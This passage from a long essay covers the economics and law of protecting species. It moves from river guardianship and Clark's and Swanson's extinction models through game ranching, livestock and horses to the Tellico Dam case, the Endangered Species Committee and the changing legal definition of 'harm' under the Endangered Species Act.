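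The best-known guardians are those of the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Māori of the Whanganui had pursued claims to the river since the nineteenth century, and in 2017 Parliament settled them by declaring the river a legal person, with one guardian nominated by the Māori tribes and one by the government. It also provided NZ$30 million for the river's health. But the law left existing private rights in place, including those of a hydroelectric scheme that diverts water from the upper reaches. The guardians therefore have most influence over future uses of the river, while the diversion, its largest existing use, continues much as before.

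Critics ask what a river's rights include and who owes what to whom. In 2017 a court in Uttarakhand, India, declared the Ganges and Yamuna to be legal persons and named state officials as their guardians. The state appealed, asking among other things whether flood victims could sue the officials for damages. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farm sued, fearing liability for its fertiliser, and a federal judge struck the measure down in 2020 because it was too vague for anyone to know what it prohibited.

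A guardian may also have its own interests. Officials who speak for a river may work for the same government that wants to dam it. Local people who depend on the river have better reasons to protect it, but they too may want something other than what is best for the fish.

Clear rights can stop a profitable project if a court will enforce them. Ecuador put the rights of nature into its constitution in 2008, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court relied on them to block mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest with many rare species. Enforcement has been much weaker on Colombia's Atrato River. In 2016 the country's Constitutional Court recognised the river's rights and told the government and local communities to appoint guardians. But armed groups control much of the region, and illegal gold miners have kept dredging the riverbed and polluting the water with mercury.

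## When usefulness protects a species, from 1973

An animal that earns money for its owner might not need a guardian or a donor. *Whales for Sale* supports this idea by noting that cats, dogs, chickens, cows and horses are far from extinction. People own these animals, but nobody owned the whales, so every whaler had a reason to kill as many as possible before others did.

In 1973 Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed that ownership might not have saved the whales either. If an animal breeds slowly enough, its owner may make the most money by killing every one and investing the proceeds.

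### Clark's condition

The whaling that prompted this work expanded greatly from 1926, when Norwegian whalers introduced factory ships that could work far out at sea, according to Clark and Lamberson's *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling* (1982). Whalers killed almost 30,000 blue whales in the 1930–31 season. By 1970, estimates of the number left ranged from 600 to 3,000, according to Sports Illustrated's *When a Race Breathes No More* (1970). Economists blamed open access for the decline, meaning that anyone could hunt.

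Clark asked what a single owner would do. To such an owner a living whale is like money in the bank, and the calves are the interest. The owner should kill the whale if the money would grow faster somewhere else. Clark found that extinction is the most profitable policy when two conditions hold:

- the interest rate is far enough above the fastest rate at which the population can grow;
- hunters can still make a profit on the last remaining animals.

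Blue whales can increase by perhaps 4 to 5 per cent a year at most, according to Onofri and Nunes (2015), in *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales*. In a standard model, a population's yearly growth is

gN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of animals, K is the number the habitat can support, and g is the growth rate of a very small population. Growth slows as the habitat fills up.

Suppose a company owns 75,000 blue whales in a sea that can support 150,000, g is 5 per cent, and each whale yields a profit of $10,000. The whales increase by 1,875 a year, so the company can earn $18.75 million a year for ever without reducing their number. If it kills them all, it gets $750 million, which brings in $52.5 million a year when invested at 7 per cent.

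At a lower interest rate, the company would keep some whales. One more whale left in the sea adds g(1 − 2N/K) whales a year, which comes to 4 per cent when there are 15,000 whales. If money also earns 4 per cent, the company should keep those 15,000 and kill the other 60,000. If money earns more than 5 per cent, it should kill them all, because even a very small herd grows by no more than 5 per cent a year.

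This example assumes that the last whale is as cheap to catch as the first. Hunting usually costs more as animals become scarce, so sparing some makes the rest cheaper to catch. That is why Clark's first condition requires an interest rate some way above the growth rate. It also makes his second condition hard to meet. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, showed that if the cost of catching the last animals rises without limit, an owner will always leave some alive, however slowly they breed. Sinn added that rising costs may not save them. If hunting is profitable until only 2,000 whales are left, but a population below 3,000 cannot sustain itself, open hunting will still lead to extinction.

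Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied cases in which profit is not proportional to the catch, for example because a large catch lowers the price. They found that extinction was the best policy in these cases only if the population was small to begin with.

For faster-breeding whales, the most profitable policy can leave most of them alive. *Economics and the Resumption of Commercial Whaling* modelled the minke whales of the north-east Atlantic. Under some plausible prices and costs, hunting was unprofitable and the population settled at about 82,000 adults. Even with high prices and efficient boats, the most profitable number to keep was between 51,000 and 59,000.

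Economists still disagree about how often Clark's result applies. In 2007 Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn argued that fishers with secure rights would usually want large stocks, because plentiful fish are cheaper to catch. Clark and others replied that this saving can be very small for fish that gather in dense schools, because boats can find them even when few are left.

### Swanson's revision

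Clark's model suited the sea, where people have few other uses for the habitat. On land, a species competes with farms for space. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, therefore added the costs of land and management to the model.

In Swanson's version, a species keeps a hectare only if the hectare earns as much that way as its price would earn elsewhere:

vh / P = i

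Here v is what one more living animal is worth to the owner, h is the number of animals a year that one more hectare adds, P is the price of the hectare and i is the interest rate. If the left side stays below i however little land the species has, it will lose all of it. Swanson, in *The International Regulation of Extinction*, describes three routes by which a species that earns too little can die out:

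- Mining: the species is valuable but grows slowly, so its owner sells the whole stock and invests the money. Swanson's example is tropical hardwood, and Clark's whales also fit.
- Land conversion: the species has little or no known value, and people put its habitat to another use. Many insects and plants disappear in this way when ranchers clear a forest.
- Overexploitation: the species is worth something to hunters but too little for the government to pay for guards, so anyone can take it.

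Mining and overexploitation are expropriation, while land conversion is usually incidental displacement. Swanson writes in *The Underlying Causes of Biodiversity Decline* that species threatened by land conversion are "undercut rather than overexploited". Having no value to hunters does not protect these species, because they still need land that somebody else can use.

To illustrate the comparison, suppose ranch land in dry country costs $60 a hectare and money earns 10 per cent a year, so each hectare has to bring in at least $6 a year. Ten hectares support one cow or one antelope.

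The rancher can sell a fifth of the cattle each year at a profit of $350 a head, or $7 a hectare. The antelope breed faster, so the rancher can sell a quarter of them each year. But as meat they bring only $120 each, or $3 a hectare, so the rancher will give the grass to the cattle.

If trophy hunters raise the average profit on an antelope to $400, wildlife brings in $10 a hectare. After paying $1 a hectare for guards, the rancher makes $9 and has a reason to replace the cattle with antelope. But if the state owns the antelope and keeps half the income, the rancher makes only $4 and will go back to cattle. A beef subsidy of $3 a hectare would have the same effect.

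Swanson's main real-world example is the African elephant, whose numbers fell from about 1.34 million in 1979 to 609,000 in 1989. An elephant needs about half a square kilometre of good grazing land and may trample crops, and a herd grows by at most 6 per cent a year. Ivory sold for more than $140 a kilogram in Japan, but poachers received only $5 to $10, and the countries that had to support the elephants earned little.

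Sudan, the Central African Republic, Tanzania and Zambia each spent $20 or less per square kilometre on their parks. On Swanson's figures, they together lost about 525,000 elephants, over 70 per cent of the continent's net loss. A study of rhinos had suggested that keeping numbers steady took about $215 per square kilometre. But spending explains only part of the pattern. Kenya spent $188 and lost three-quarters of its elephants, while Botswana spent $10 and its count more than tripled. The counts were also rough, and elephants cross borders.

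Swanson disagreed with Clark's followers about trade. In Clark's model, a lower price for ivory makes hunting less attractive and so helps the elephant. In 1989 the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, voted to ban the international ivory trade. Swanson thought such bans make a species less worth keeping and so only replace one route to extinction with another. But he accepted that where anyone can hunt, a slightly higher price speeds up the killing. A high price can protect an animal only if somebody controls access to it and receives the money.

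### Wool and skins

The vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama, has some of the finest wool in the world. By the 1960s hunters had reduced it to perhaps 10,000 animals. Today there are about 500,000, and Andean villagers round them up, shear them and let them go. A vicuña can be shorn again after a couple of years, so villagers who hold the right to its wool have a reason to keep it alive.

However, the recovery began after governments banned hunting, and the number of vicuñas had already risen several times over before villagers began exporting wool from live animals. Trade probably helped afterwards by persuading herders to share pasture with vicuñas, but the villagers' share of the proceeds is small. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a Peruvian community received about $280 for the fibre in a sweater that the fashion house Loro Piana sold for about $9,000. Poachers still kill vicuñas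 to shear them because that is quicker than catching them alive.

Crocodile ranchers collect eggs from wild nests and raise the young for their skins, which gives landowners a reason not to drain their swamps. In Australia's Northern Territory, saltwater crocodiles increased from about 3,000 in 1971 to around 100,000. A hunting ban came first here too, but the egg money has probably made landowners more willing to tolerate an animal that eats cattle and sometimes people.

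In Louisiana, where most of the coastal marsh is privately owned, landowners sell alligator eggs to ranchers. The state's alligator population has grown from fewer than 100,000 to about 2 million since the 1960s. The income from eggs depends on demand for luxury leather. When that demand collapsed in 2009, ranchers collected only a small fraction of the usual number of eggs.

The Siamese crocodile has benefited much less. Thai farms hold more than a million crocodiles, many of them hybrids, but fewer than 1,000 adult Siamese crocodiles survive in the wild. Farmers who breed crocodiles in concrete pens don't need wild nests, so they have no reason to pay anyone to protect swamps.

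### Game ranches and CAMPFIRE

Southern Africa comes closest to a test of Swanson's argument. From the 1960s, its governments gave landowners more control over the wild animals on their land. South Africa went further in 1991 with a law that says owners of properly fenced land still own their game if it escapes. Many cattle farmers switched to antelope, buffalo and zebra, which they sold to hunters, butchers, tourist lodges and one another.

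In 2016 Andrew Taylor and colleagues estimated that South Africa had about 9,000 wildlife ranches with roughly 6 million large herbivores. Rough estimates for the whole country in the mid-twentieth century were about half a million. In Kenya, which banned hunting in 1977 and kept wildlife in state ownership, Joseph Ogutu and colleagues found that wildlife numbers on the rangelands fell by 68 per cent between 1977 and 2016. The contrast supports Swanson, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Kenya's rural population also grew very quickly, and many herders lost open range as people divided it into plots.

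Ranchers also change the wildlife they keep. Some kill predators that eat valuable antelope. Others breed rare colours, such as golden wildebeest, because buyers pay more for them. High fences stop migration. South African breeders keep about 8,000 lions in captivity, many of them for hunters to shoot in enclosures. This breeding does little for lions in the wild.

The rhino breeder John Hume ran out of money when the market he expected never opened. By 2023 he had about 2,000 white rhinos, more than a tenth of the world's total. He had hoped to pay for them by selling their horns, which grow back after trimming, but the international ban on the trade stayed in force. He put the herd up for auction and received no bids. The conservation charity African Parks then bought it and began moving the rhinos to protected areas.

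Zimbabwe tried to bring the benefits of wildlife to poorer people on communal land, where elephants raided their crops. Under the CAMPFIRE programme, which began in 1989, district councils could sell hunting rights and pass the money on to villages. Peter Frost and Ivan Bond found that communities had received more than $20 million by 2001, 89 per cent of it from trophy hunting. Some villages used the money for schools and clinics, and some set aside land for wildlife.

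The payments were too small to compete with farming for most households. Bond calculated that the median payment per household fell from about $19 in 1989 to $4.49 in 1996, and 12 of the 37 districts in the programme earned 97 per cent of its revenue. Councils often kept much of the money, as the state did in the ranch example. Meanwhile, migrants cleared land in the Zambezi valley to grow cotton. The programme also depended on foreign hunters, many of them American. In 2014 the United States suspended imports of elephant trophies from Zimbabwe, and many American hunters cancelled their trips.

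### The case against selling wildlife

Opponents of commercial use argue that a legal market helps smugglers hide poached ivory, since customs officers cannot easily tell it from legal ivory. A legal market may also make buying ivory respectable again. In 2008 CITES allowed four African countries to sell stockpiled ivory to China and Japan. Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar estimated in 2016 that the sale increased illegal ivory production by about 66 per cent. Other researchers disputed their statistics, and rising Chinese incomes may explain part of the increase. Many supporters of the sale had expected it to reduce poaching, but nobody has shown that it did.

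Demand can also move from one species to the next. In *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, Taylor and Weder (2023) describe how rising incomes in Asia increased demand for shark fin soup. In their model, several species supply the same product. When one becomes scarce, buyers turn to those that remain, so the total catch can hold up while one species after another collapses. A reduced population normally grows faster, which helps it recover, but habitat loss weakens this effect and brings the extinctions closer together. They found that CITES protected sharks only long after population data had shown the danger, and then only weakly.

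Many people also object to trophy hunting on moral grounds. An elephant shot by a hunter gains nothing from the fee, even if the fee pays for guards who protect the rest of the herd. Supporters of CAMPFIRE reply that a ban also kills elephants, because villagers who earn nothing from them will poison them or plough up their range. Both claims can be true, because a policy can keep a species numerous and still be bad for many of its members.

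### Livestock

In Swanson's theory, farm animals have been very successful. People have invested in a few species for thousands of years, and a country that wants to feed itself can copy the breeds, feeds and machinery that others have developed. Swanson says it is cheaper to adopt agriculture than to adapt it to local species. As a result, about twenty species of plants and animals produce most of the world's food. Between 1960 and 1980, the share of land in developing countries used for such species rose by 37.5 per cent.

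Chickens pass Clark's test easily, because they multiply far faster than money grows at any normal interest rate. More than 25 billion are alive at any time. But a farmer who needs a steady supply of chickens gains nothing by letting one grow old. Farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks, although a hen can live for several years. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks from egg-laying breeds each year, because the males will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

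Usefulness did not protect the wild ancestors of cattle either. There are about 1.5 billion cattle today, but the last known aurochs, the wild ox from which people bred them, died in Poland in 1627. Farmers had taken most of its range, partly to graze cattle. Domestic breeds can also die out when farmers switch to more productive ones. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reported that nearly 100 livestock breeds became extinct between 2000 and 2014, many for this reason.

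### Horses and mules

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Over the same period, the number of tractors rose from a few tens of thousands to more than 4.5 million, while cars and lorries replaced horses on the roads. Writers on AI have since used the collapse as a warning about what happens to workers whose labour loses its value.

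The horses were as strong as ever, but they cost too much to feed. In 1915, growing their feed took about 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. A tractor used no fuel when idle, and a farmer who bought one could grow food for sale on the land that had fed the horses.

Much of the decline happened because farmers stopped breeding replacements. A working horse might last fifteen years or more, so numbers could fall steadily as old animals died. Owners also sold many horses for slaughter. As with old dairy cows, some owners made more by selling a horse that no longer earned its keep than by keeping it. Slaughterhouses turned the horses into fertiliser, glue and, from the 1920s, tinned dog food.

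Mules fared worse than horses. There were nearly 6 million in the mid-1920s, and farms now have only a few hundred thousand mules, donkeys and burros combined. Almost all mules are sterile, so breeders have to mate a donkey with a horse to produce each new one. Most breeders had wanted mules for work, and few people wanted them for anything else.

Horses were also in demand for riding, competition and racing, which are now their main uses, and Americans became rich enough to keep millions of them for pleasure. The American Horse Council's 2023 survey put the number in the United States at about 6.6 million. The figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, which covered only farms, but horses clearly did not disappear.

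Affection also gave some horses legal protection. In the 1950s Velma Johnston, a Nevada secretary, began a campaign against hunters who rounded up wild horses for pet food. Congress protected wild horses and burros on public land in 1971, and about 73,000 now live there. The government considers this more than the land can support and has removed tens of thousands of others. It spends over $100 million a year managing the animals, much of it on feeding those it has removed. The law does not protect privately owned horses, and about 20,000 a year still go from the United States to slaughterhouses in Canada and Mexico, including racehorses that have become too slow to win.

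## The snail darter and the Tellico Dam, 1973 to 2025

The snail darter is a fish about three inches long with no market value. In the mid-1970s, its only known home was a stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation owned by the US government, was about to turn into a lake. TVA wanted nothing from the fish and would have built the same dam if the fish had not lived there, so this was incidental displacement. The darter could not bargain, but the law protected it for a few years.

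### Section 7

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it unlawful to kill, capture or hurt a listed animal. Section 7 deals with projects that threaten a species by damaging its habitat. It requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they carry out, fund or authorise jeopardises the continued existence of a listed species or destroys its critical habitat, an area the government has designated as essential to the species.

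Harrington (1981), in *The Endangered Species Act and the Search for Balance*, explains that section 7 of the Act was much stricter than the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The 1969 law required an agency to study a project's environmental effects and take them into account, but the agency could then go ahead. Under section 7, it had to change or cancel a project that threatened a listed species, however valuable the project was. Section 7 also covered the many private developments that needed a federal permit, and any citizen could sue to enforce it.

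Senator Jake Garn of Utah feared that there were enough obscure species to stop all development in the country. Harrington found little sign of this. The Fish and Wildlife Service had consulted other agencies about 20,000 times, and only a handful of consultations had led to unresolvable conflicts. In Mississippi, a court stopped work on a highway through the habitat of the last 40 Mississippi sandhill cranes, but the builders finished the highway after making changes the Service suggested.

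### Who sued, and why

TVA had considered damming the Little Tennessee since 1936. By the time work began in 1967, it expected most of the benefits to come from recreation and lakeside development, according to a staff report from the Department of the Interior (1979). The lake would cover only 16,500 acres, but TVA acquired about 38,000 because it planned to make the rest available for homes and industry. It therefore expropriated the farmers, though it paid them, but displaced the snail darter only incidentally.

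Many people opposed the dam before anyone had heard of the snail darter. Anglers valued the river's trout, and farmers did not want to sell. The lake would also flood Echota, once the sacred capital of the Cherokee, and Tanasi, the town that gave Tennessee its name. A lawsuit under the 1969 law held up construction for 21 months, until TVA produced an adequate study of the dam's effects.

In August 1973 David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, found the darter while exploring the river. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months later. Hank Hill, a law student at the university, saw that the fish might stop the dam and took the idea to his law teacher, Zygmunt Plater. They and others petitioned the government to list the darter, which it did in October 1975. TVA kept building, so Hill, Plater and Donald Cohen sued in February 1976.

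The New York Review of Books reported from the valley that the fish was only one of many urgent reasons to oppose the dam. In a paper quoted in Defector's *This Week in Maligned Little Fish*, Plater called the fish "a canary in the coal mine". His opponents thought he was using an obscure fish as a pretext. The plaintiffs wanted to save the valley as well as the darter, but the government could compel farmers to sell, and no law protected the Cherokee sites as firmly as section 7 protected the fish.

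The darter's listing made it an obstacle for TVA, which tried to solve the problem by moving the fish. In 1975 TVA biologists began transferring darters to the nearby Hiwassee River. If the fish did well there, TVA could argue that the dam would not exterminate the species.

### The Supreme Court's decision

The trial judge found that the dam would probably jeopardise the darter's survival but refused to stop a project that was so nearly finished. An appeals court reversed that decision. In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against TVA.

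In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court majority that section 7 of the Endangered Species Act made no exception for projects already under way. He conceded that it might seem curious to abandon a dam that had cost over $100 million for a three-inch fish. But earlier laws had told agencies to protect endangered species only where this was practicable and consistent with their main purposes, and Congress had dropped those words in 1973. Burger concluded that Congress meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost".

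TVA's best argument was that Congress had kept funding the dam after learning about the fish. Burger replied that legislators who vote for a budget may assume that agencies will spend the money lawfully, so a vote for funds does not implicitly repeal another law. He also refused to weigh the dam's cost against the darter's value because, in his view, Congress had treated the value of endangered species as "incalculable".

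Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, thought that Congress could not have meant the Act to stop a project that was substantially complete when the threat to a species was discovered. He predicted that Congress would soon amend the law. Justice William Rehnquist argued separately that judges could refuse to issue an injunction even when an agency was violating the Act.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *A critique of TVA v. Hill* objects that the words "whatever the cost" and "incalculable" have no basis in the text of the Act. That is a fair criticism of Burger's rhetoric, but his decision did not depend on those words. The Act required agencies to avoid jeopardising listed species and did not mention cost.

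### The committee's arithmetic

Within five months, Congress amended the Act to create the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad", which consisted of six senior federal officials and a representative of the affected state or states. Five of the seven votes could exempt a project from section 7, but only if there was no "reasonable and prudent" alternative, the project's benefits clearly outweighed those of alternatives that would conserve the species, and the project was in the public interest. Congress gave the committee 90 days to decide on Tellico and on Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming. If it made no decision by then, both would be exempt.

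The alternative for Tellico was to remove part of the dam and develop the valley for farming and river recreation. The staff compared the two plans in millions of dollars a year. They left out the money that TVA had already spent, since neither plan could recover it, but counted the land, which TVA could still sell for about $40 million.

| | Finish the reservoir | Develop the river |
|---|---|---|
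| Measured benefits | 6.50 | 5.10 |
| Remaining construction and running costs | 3.19 | 2.26 |
| Opportunity cost of the land | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Net result | −0.72 | −1.19 |

The reservoir's main benefits were electricity and recreation, while the river's were recreation and farming. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, said that although the project was 95 per cent complete, "it doesn't pay", even counting only the cost of finishing it. He moved to deny the exemption, and on 23 January 1979 the committee agreed unanimously.

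Schultze's remark depended on an assumption about interest rates. The staff spread construction costs over 50 years at 6⅝ per cent but used 10 per cent for the land, because a private owner would expect a higher return. At 6⅝ per cent, the land would have cost about $2.8 million a year, and the reservoir would have shown a gain of about $0.5 million. The case for denying the exemption held at either rate, because the reservoir came out less than half a million dollars a year ahead of the river plan, before counting the Cherokee sites or the fish, and so its benefits did not clearly outweigh the river plan's.

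The darter's value had little influence on the result. The staff discussed its scientific, aesthetic and historical value but didn't put a price on any of it. They thought the fish had no historical value yet, though the controversy would probably create some. The committee spared the fish because the dam was a poor investment, so the vote is no evidence that it would have stopped a profitable dam.

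The Grayrocks case went differently because the two sides had already made a deal. The dam would take water from a river system that whooping cranes depended on, and only about 115 of the birds were left in the wild. Nebraska and two environmental groups had won a court order against it under section 7. The builders then agreed to limit their use of water and to pay $7.5 million into a trust fund for the cranes' habitat, and the committee made these terms a condition of the exemption, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979). As in Coase's examples, a legal right gave one side something to bargain with, though here human sponsors had to use it on the cranes' behalf.

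### The rider

Tellico's supporters, who had some evidence of local support, went back to Congress. When Tennessee congressmen sent a questionnaire to 190,000 households, about 13,000 replied, and 82 per cent of those wanted the dam finished. In June 1979 Representative John Duncan added a rider, an unrelated clause, to an energy and water funding bill. Senator Howard Baker steered the rider through the Senate, which narrowly accepted it.

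The Supreme Court had refused to treat funding for the dam as an implied repeal of the Endangered Species Act. The rider explicitly ordered TVA to finish the dam regardless of that act or any other law. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September. Cherokee plaintiffs sued to protect their graves and sacred places, but lost. Federal marshals evicted the last farmers in November, and TVA closed the dam's gates on the 29th. Developers later built a large retirement community beside the lake.

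Harrington's article helps explain why the protection failed. Section 7 spread its benefits thinly across the country, while the costs fell on the few places that lost a dam or a refinery. Legislators rarely adopt such policies, and he suggests that they adopted this one because nobody knew in 1973 who the losers would be. Once the people around Tellico knew they would be among them, their representatives had a strong reason to fight for an exemption. The darter's defenders had won in court but could not match those representatives in Congress.

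Congress exempted the Tellico Dam by name but left section 7 in force for other projects, subject to exemptions by the committee. The darter's lawyers failed to save the river, but their case left a Supreme Court precedent that later plaintiffs could use for other species.

### What became of the fish

In January 1979 TVA's biologists believed they had moved enough darters to the Hiwassee to save the species, but biologists at the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1979) were not convinced. After Congress exempted the dam, a Service official said the transplanted fish probably had a poor chance of surviving in the long term.

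TVA's biologists turned out to be right. The fish settled in the Hiwassee and Holston rivers and probably spread into two other rivers. In the early 1980s biologists also found darters in several places where nobody had put them, including South Chickamauga Creek and the Sequatchie River. The government reclassified the species from endangered to threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removing the Snail Darter From the List of Endangered and Threatened Wildlife* (2022) gives the fish's current range as seven reservoirs and 12 tributaries of the Tennessee River. The fish no longer lives in the main channel of the Little Tennessee.

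The species might therefore have survived the dam without any help. But TVA had searched widely for other populations before 1979 and found no self-sustaining ones. When the Court ruled, the best evidence was that closing the gates would destroy the darter's only natural home, and extinction would have been irreversible. The darter's survival was only a partial success for the people who sued, since most of them had wanted to save the valley too.

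In January 2025 Ghezelayagh, Near and colleagues reported, based on DNA and other evidence, that the snail darter was an eastern population of the stargazing darter, a species described in 1886, rather than a separate species. "There is, technically, no snail darter," Thomas Near, an ichthyologist at Yale, told the New York Times, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Tiny Endangered Fish Delayed a Dam's Construction in the 1970s*. In response, Plater called the researchers "lumpers", biologists who tend to merge species that others keep apart.

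Legal Planet's *What Is a Species* (2025) points out that the Act can also protect a subspecies or a distinct population, so the plaintiffs might have won even if the court had known of the finding. The finding is also not evidence that anyone invented a species to stop the dam. TVA suggested in 1975 that the darter might not be a distinct species, but in 1979 the committee's staff found nothing in the record to support that doubt.

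The study was useful to opponents of the Act. The Center for Biological Diversity (2025), a conservation group, complained that Republican politicians were using it to argue for weaker protection. Near told Yale Scientific's *Little Fish Big Dam* (2025) that he had hesitated before publishing and that the backlash from conservationists was brutal. He thinks telling the truth about the darter will make conservationists more credible.

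### The committee since 1979

The committee met again in 1992 and exempted 13 timber sales in Oregon forests where northern spotted owls lived. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered it to meet at least once every three months, but it did not meet until 31 March 2026, when it voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. This was the third exemption in its history and, according to *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026), the broadest.

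This time the committee relied on a previously unused clause that requires it to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. It therefore did not have to find that drilling was worth more than the alternatives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that environmental lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the United States was at war with Iran (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). Harrington had estimated that an ordinary exemption would take up to 21 months, including the biological studies. The government announced this meeting 15 days before the vote.

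Rice's whale is the animal most at risk, with about 51 remaining at the last official estimate. Federal biologists concluded in 2025 that drilling could threaten its survival unless companies took precautions, such as trying to keep ships from hitting whales. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) notes that companies had been producing oil while following the required measures. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* adds that the government had not refused a single Gulf drilling permit because of the Act.

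Several groups have sued over the exemption. Stevenson (2026) reports in *What ‘God Squad’ exemption?* that the federal fisheries agency said in April that offshore drilling regulations still protected endangered species in the Gulf. Those regulations may help the whale, but the administration that granted the exemption can also propose changing them.

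## Deliberate and incidental killing in US wildlife law, from 1982

The snail darter's defenders could stop the Tellico Dam because a federal agency was building it. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act does not cover a logger or builder who needs no federal permit or money, but Section 9 does, because it forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal. The Act defines taking as "to harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect".

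Most of these verbs describe what a hunter or collector does, but "harm" is the exception. If it includes destroying the habitat an animal depends on, section 9 protects animals from incidental displacement as well as from expropriation.

### Permits for incidental take

At first, private owners had no way to get permission for accidental killing. A builder whose bulldozers crushed a few endangered butterflies broke the law, however many survived elsewhere. This became a problem on San Bruno Mountain, just south of San Francisco, where developers wanted to build houses in the habitat of the mission blue butterfly. They agreed with local governments and conservationists to leave most of the habitat alone and to charge the new residents a yearly fee for looking after it.

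In 1982 Congress used this plan as its model for a new kind of permit. The permit allows taking that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of" an otherwise lawful activity. To get one, a landowner needs a habitat conservation plan, and the process usually runs as follows:

1. The owner surveys the land and works out with the Fish and Wildlife Service which protected animals the project is likely to kill or injure.
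2. The owner writes a plan that describes the likely harm, the steps to reduce and offset it, the money for those steps, and the alternatives the owner considered and rejected.
3. The Service publishes the application and gives the public at least 30 days to comment.
4. The Service consults its own biologists under section 7, because granting a permit is a federal action.
5. The Service grants the permit if the owner will reduce and offset the harm as far as practicable, has secured the money, and will not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild.
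6. The owner goes ahead, monitors the results and reports them. The Service can revoke the permit if the owner breaks its terms.

The permit rules make much the same distinction as the absence test. A builder who would put up the same houses on empty land can apply, but a hunter who wants a pelt or a farmer who wants a predator dead cannot. The reason for the deaths matters more than their number, so a builder may lawfully bury many burrows even though a hunter may not shoot one fox.

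In Bakersfield, California, the endangered San Joaquin kit fox dens on land where developers want to build. A plan approved in 1994 let them build there if they paid a fee for each acre to buy habitat elsewhere.

Landowners made little use of the permits at first, and the government issued only 14 in the first ten years. Many owners feared that they would pay for one set of measures and then face demands for more. In 1994 the government promised "no surprises", meaning that it would not ask for extra land or money when conditions changed if an owner kept to the plan. Hundreds of plans followed, but the promise also moved the risk of a bad plan from the owner to the taxpayer and the species.

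### Sweet Home

A logger needs a permit only if felling the trees would count as a take. In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service defined "harm" to include damage to habitat that injures or kills wildlife. In 1981 it narrowed the wording to make clear that the damage must actually kill or injure an animal, which it could do by seriously impairing the animal's breeding, feeding or sheltering.

An early test of the definition involved the palila, a Hawaiian bird that feeds mainly on the seeds of the māmane tree. The state kept wild sheep and goats on the slopes of Mauna Kea for hunters, and the animals ate the young trees. Although nobody wanted anything from the palila, federal courts held that the state was taking the bird and ordered it to remove the sheep and goats.

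In the early 1990s, logging companies, landowners and families who depended on the timber industry challenged the definition itself, objecting to its use in protecting the northern spotted owl and the red-cockaded woodpecker. The Supreme Court upheld the definition six to three in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995).

The Congressional Research Service's *Habitat Modification and the Endangered Species Act* (1995) gives the majority's three main reasons. First, "harm" had to cover something the other verbs did not, and in ordinary English it includes indirect injury. Second, one purpose of the Act was to conserve the ecosystems on which endangered species depend. Third, Congress presumably knew about the definition of "harm" and the palila case when it created permits for incidental take in 1982, yet it did not change the definition. The majority also thought the government's reading was reasonable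 enough to deserve some deference.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Clarence Thomas. He argued that to take a wild animal had always meant to kill or capture it, and that "harm" should mean something similar to the nine verbs around it. Congress had dealt with habitat separately, by restricting federal projects under section 7 and authorizing the government to buy land. He objected that the definition covered injuries nobody intended or foresaw, and that it treated a failure to breed as an injury even though no living animal was hurt. He also thought it unfair to make a farmer bear the cost of "national zoological use".

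Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted with the majority but accepted part of this criticism. In her view, the definition applied only to foreseeable harm to identifiable animals. She doubted that a later ruling in the palila case met this standard, because the loss of seedlings might not have injured any living bird.

The 1982 permits are probably the majority's best evidence that the law covers habitat destruction. Scalia replied that the permits would be useful even if it did not, for example to fishers who set out to catch an unprotected salmon and also catch an endangered one. That is true, but Congress had modelled the permits on a housing estate on San Bruno Mountain. The housing estate does not settle the argument, because the bulldozers would have crushed caterpillars directly as well as destroying their food plants.

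### The withdrawal of the definition

In April 2025 the Trump administration proposed to withdraw the definition of harm. It received about 358,000 comments and published the final rule on 14 July 2026. The rule took effect on 14 September. The Department of the Interior (2026) said the change would end "years of federal overreach".

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws and to find the best reading themselves. In the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), the two wildlife agencies use that ruling to argue that the 1995 majority found the definition permissible but did not find it the best reading. They adopt Scalia's reading instead, under which a take must be an act "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal".

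That wording fits hunting well but incidental take badly. A fisher who accidentally nets an endangered salmon is not aiming at it, yet the agencies agree that this is a take and give it as an example of what the permits are for. They say they will review each situation individually, so it is unclear how they would treat a case like the combine harvester and the mice.

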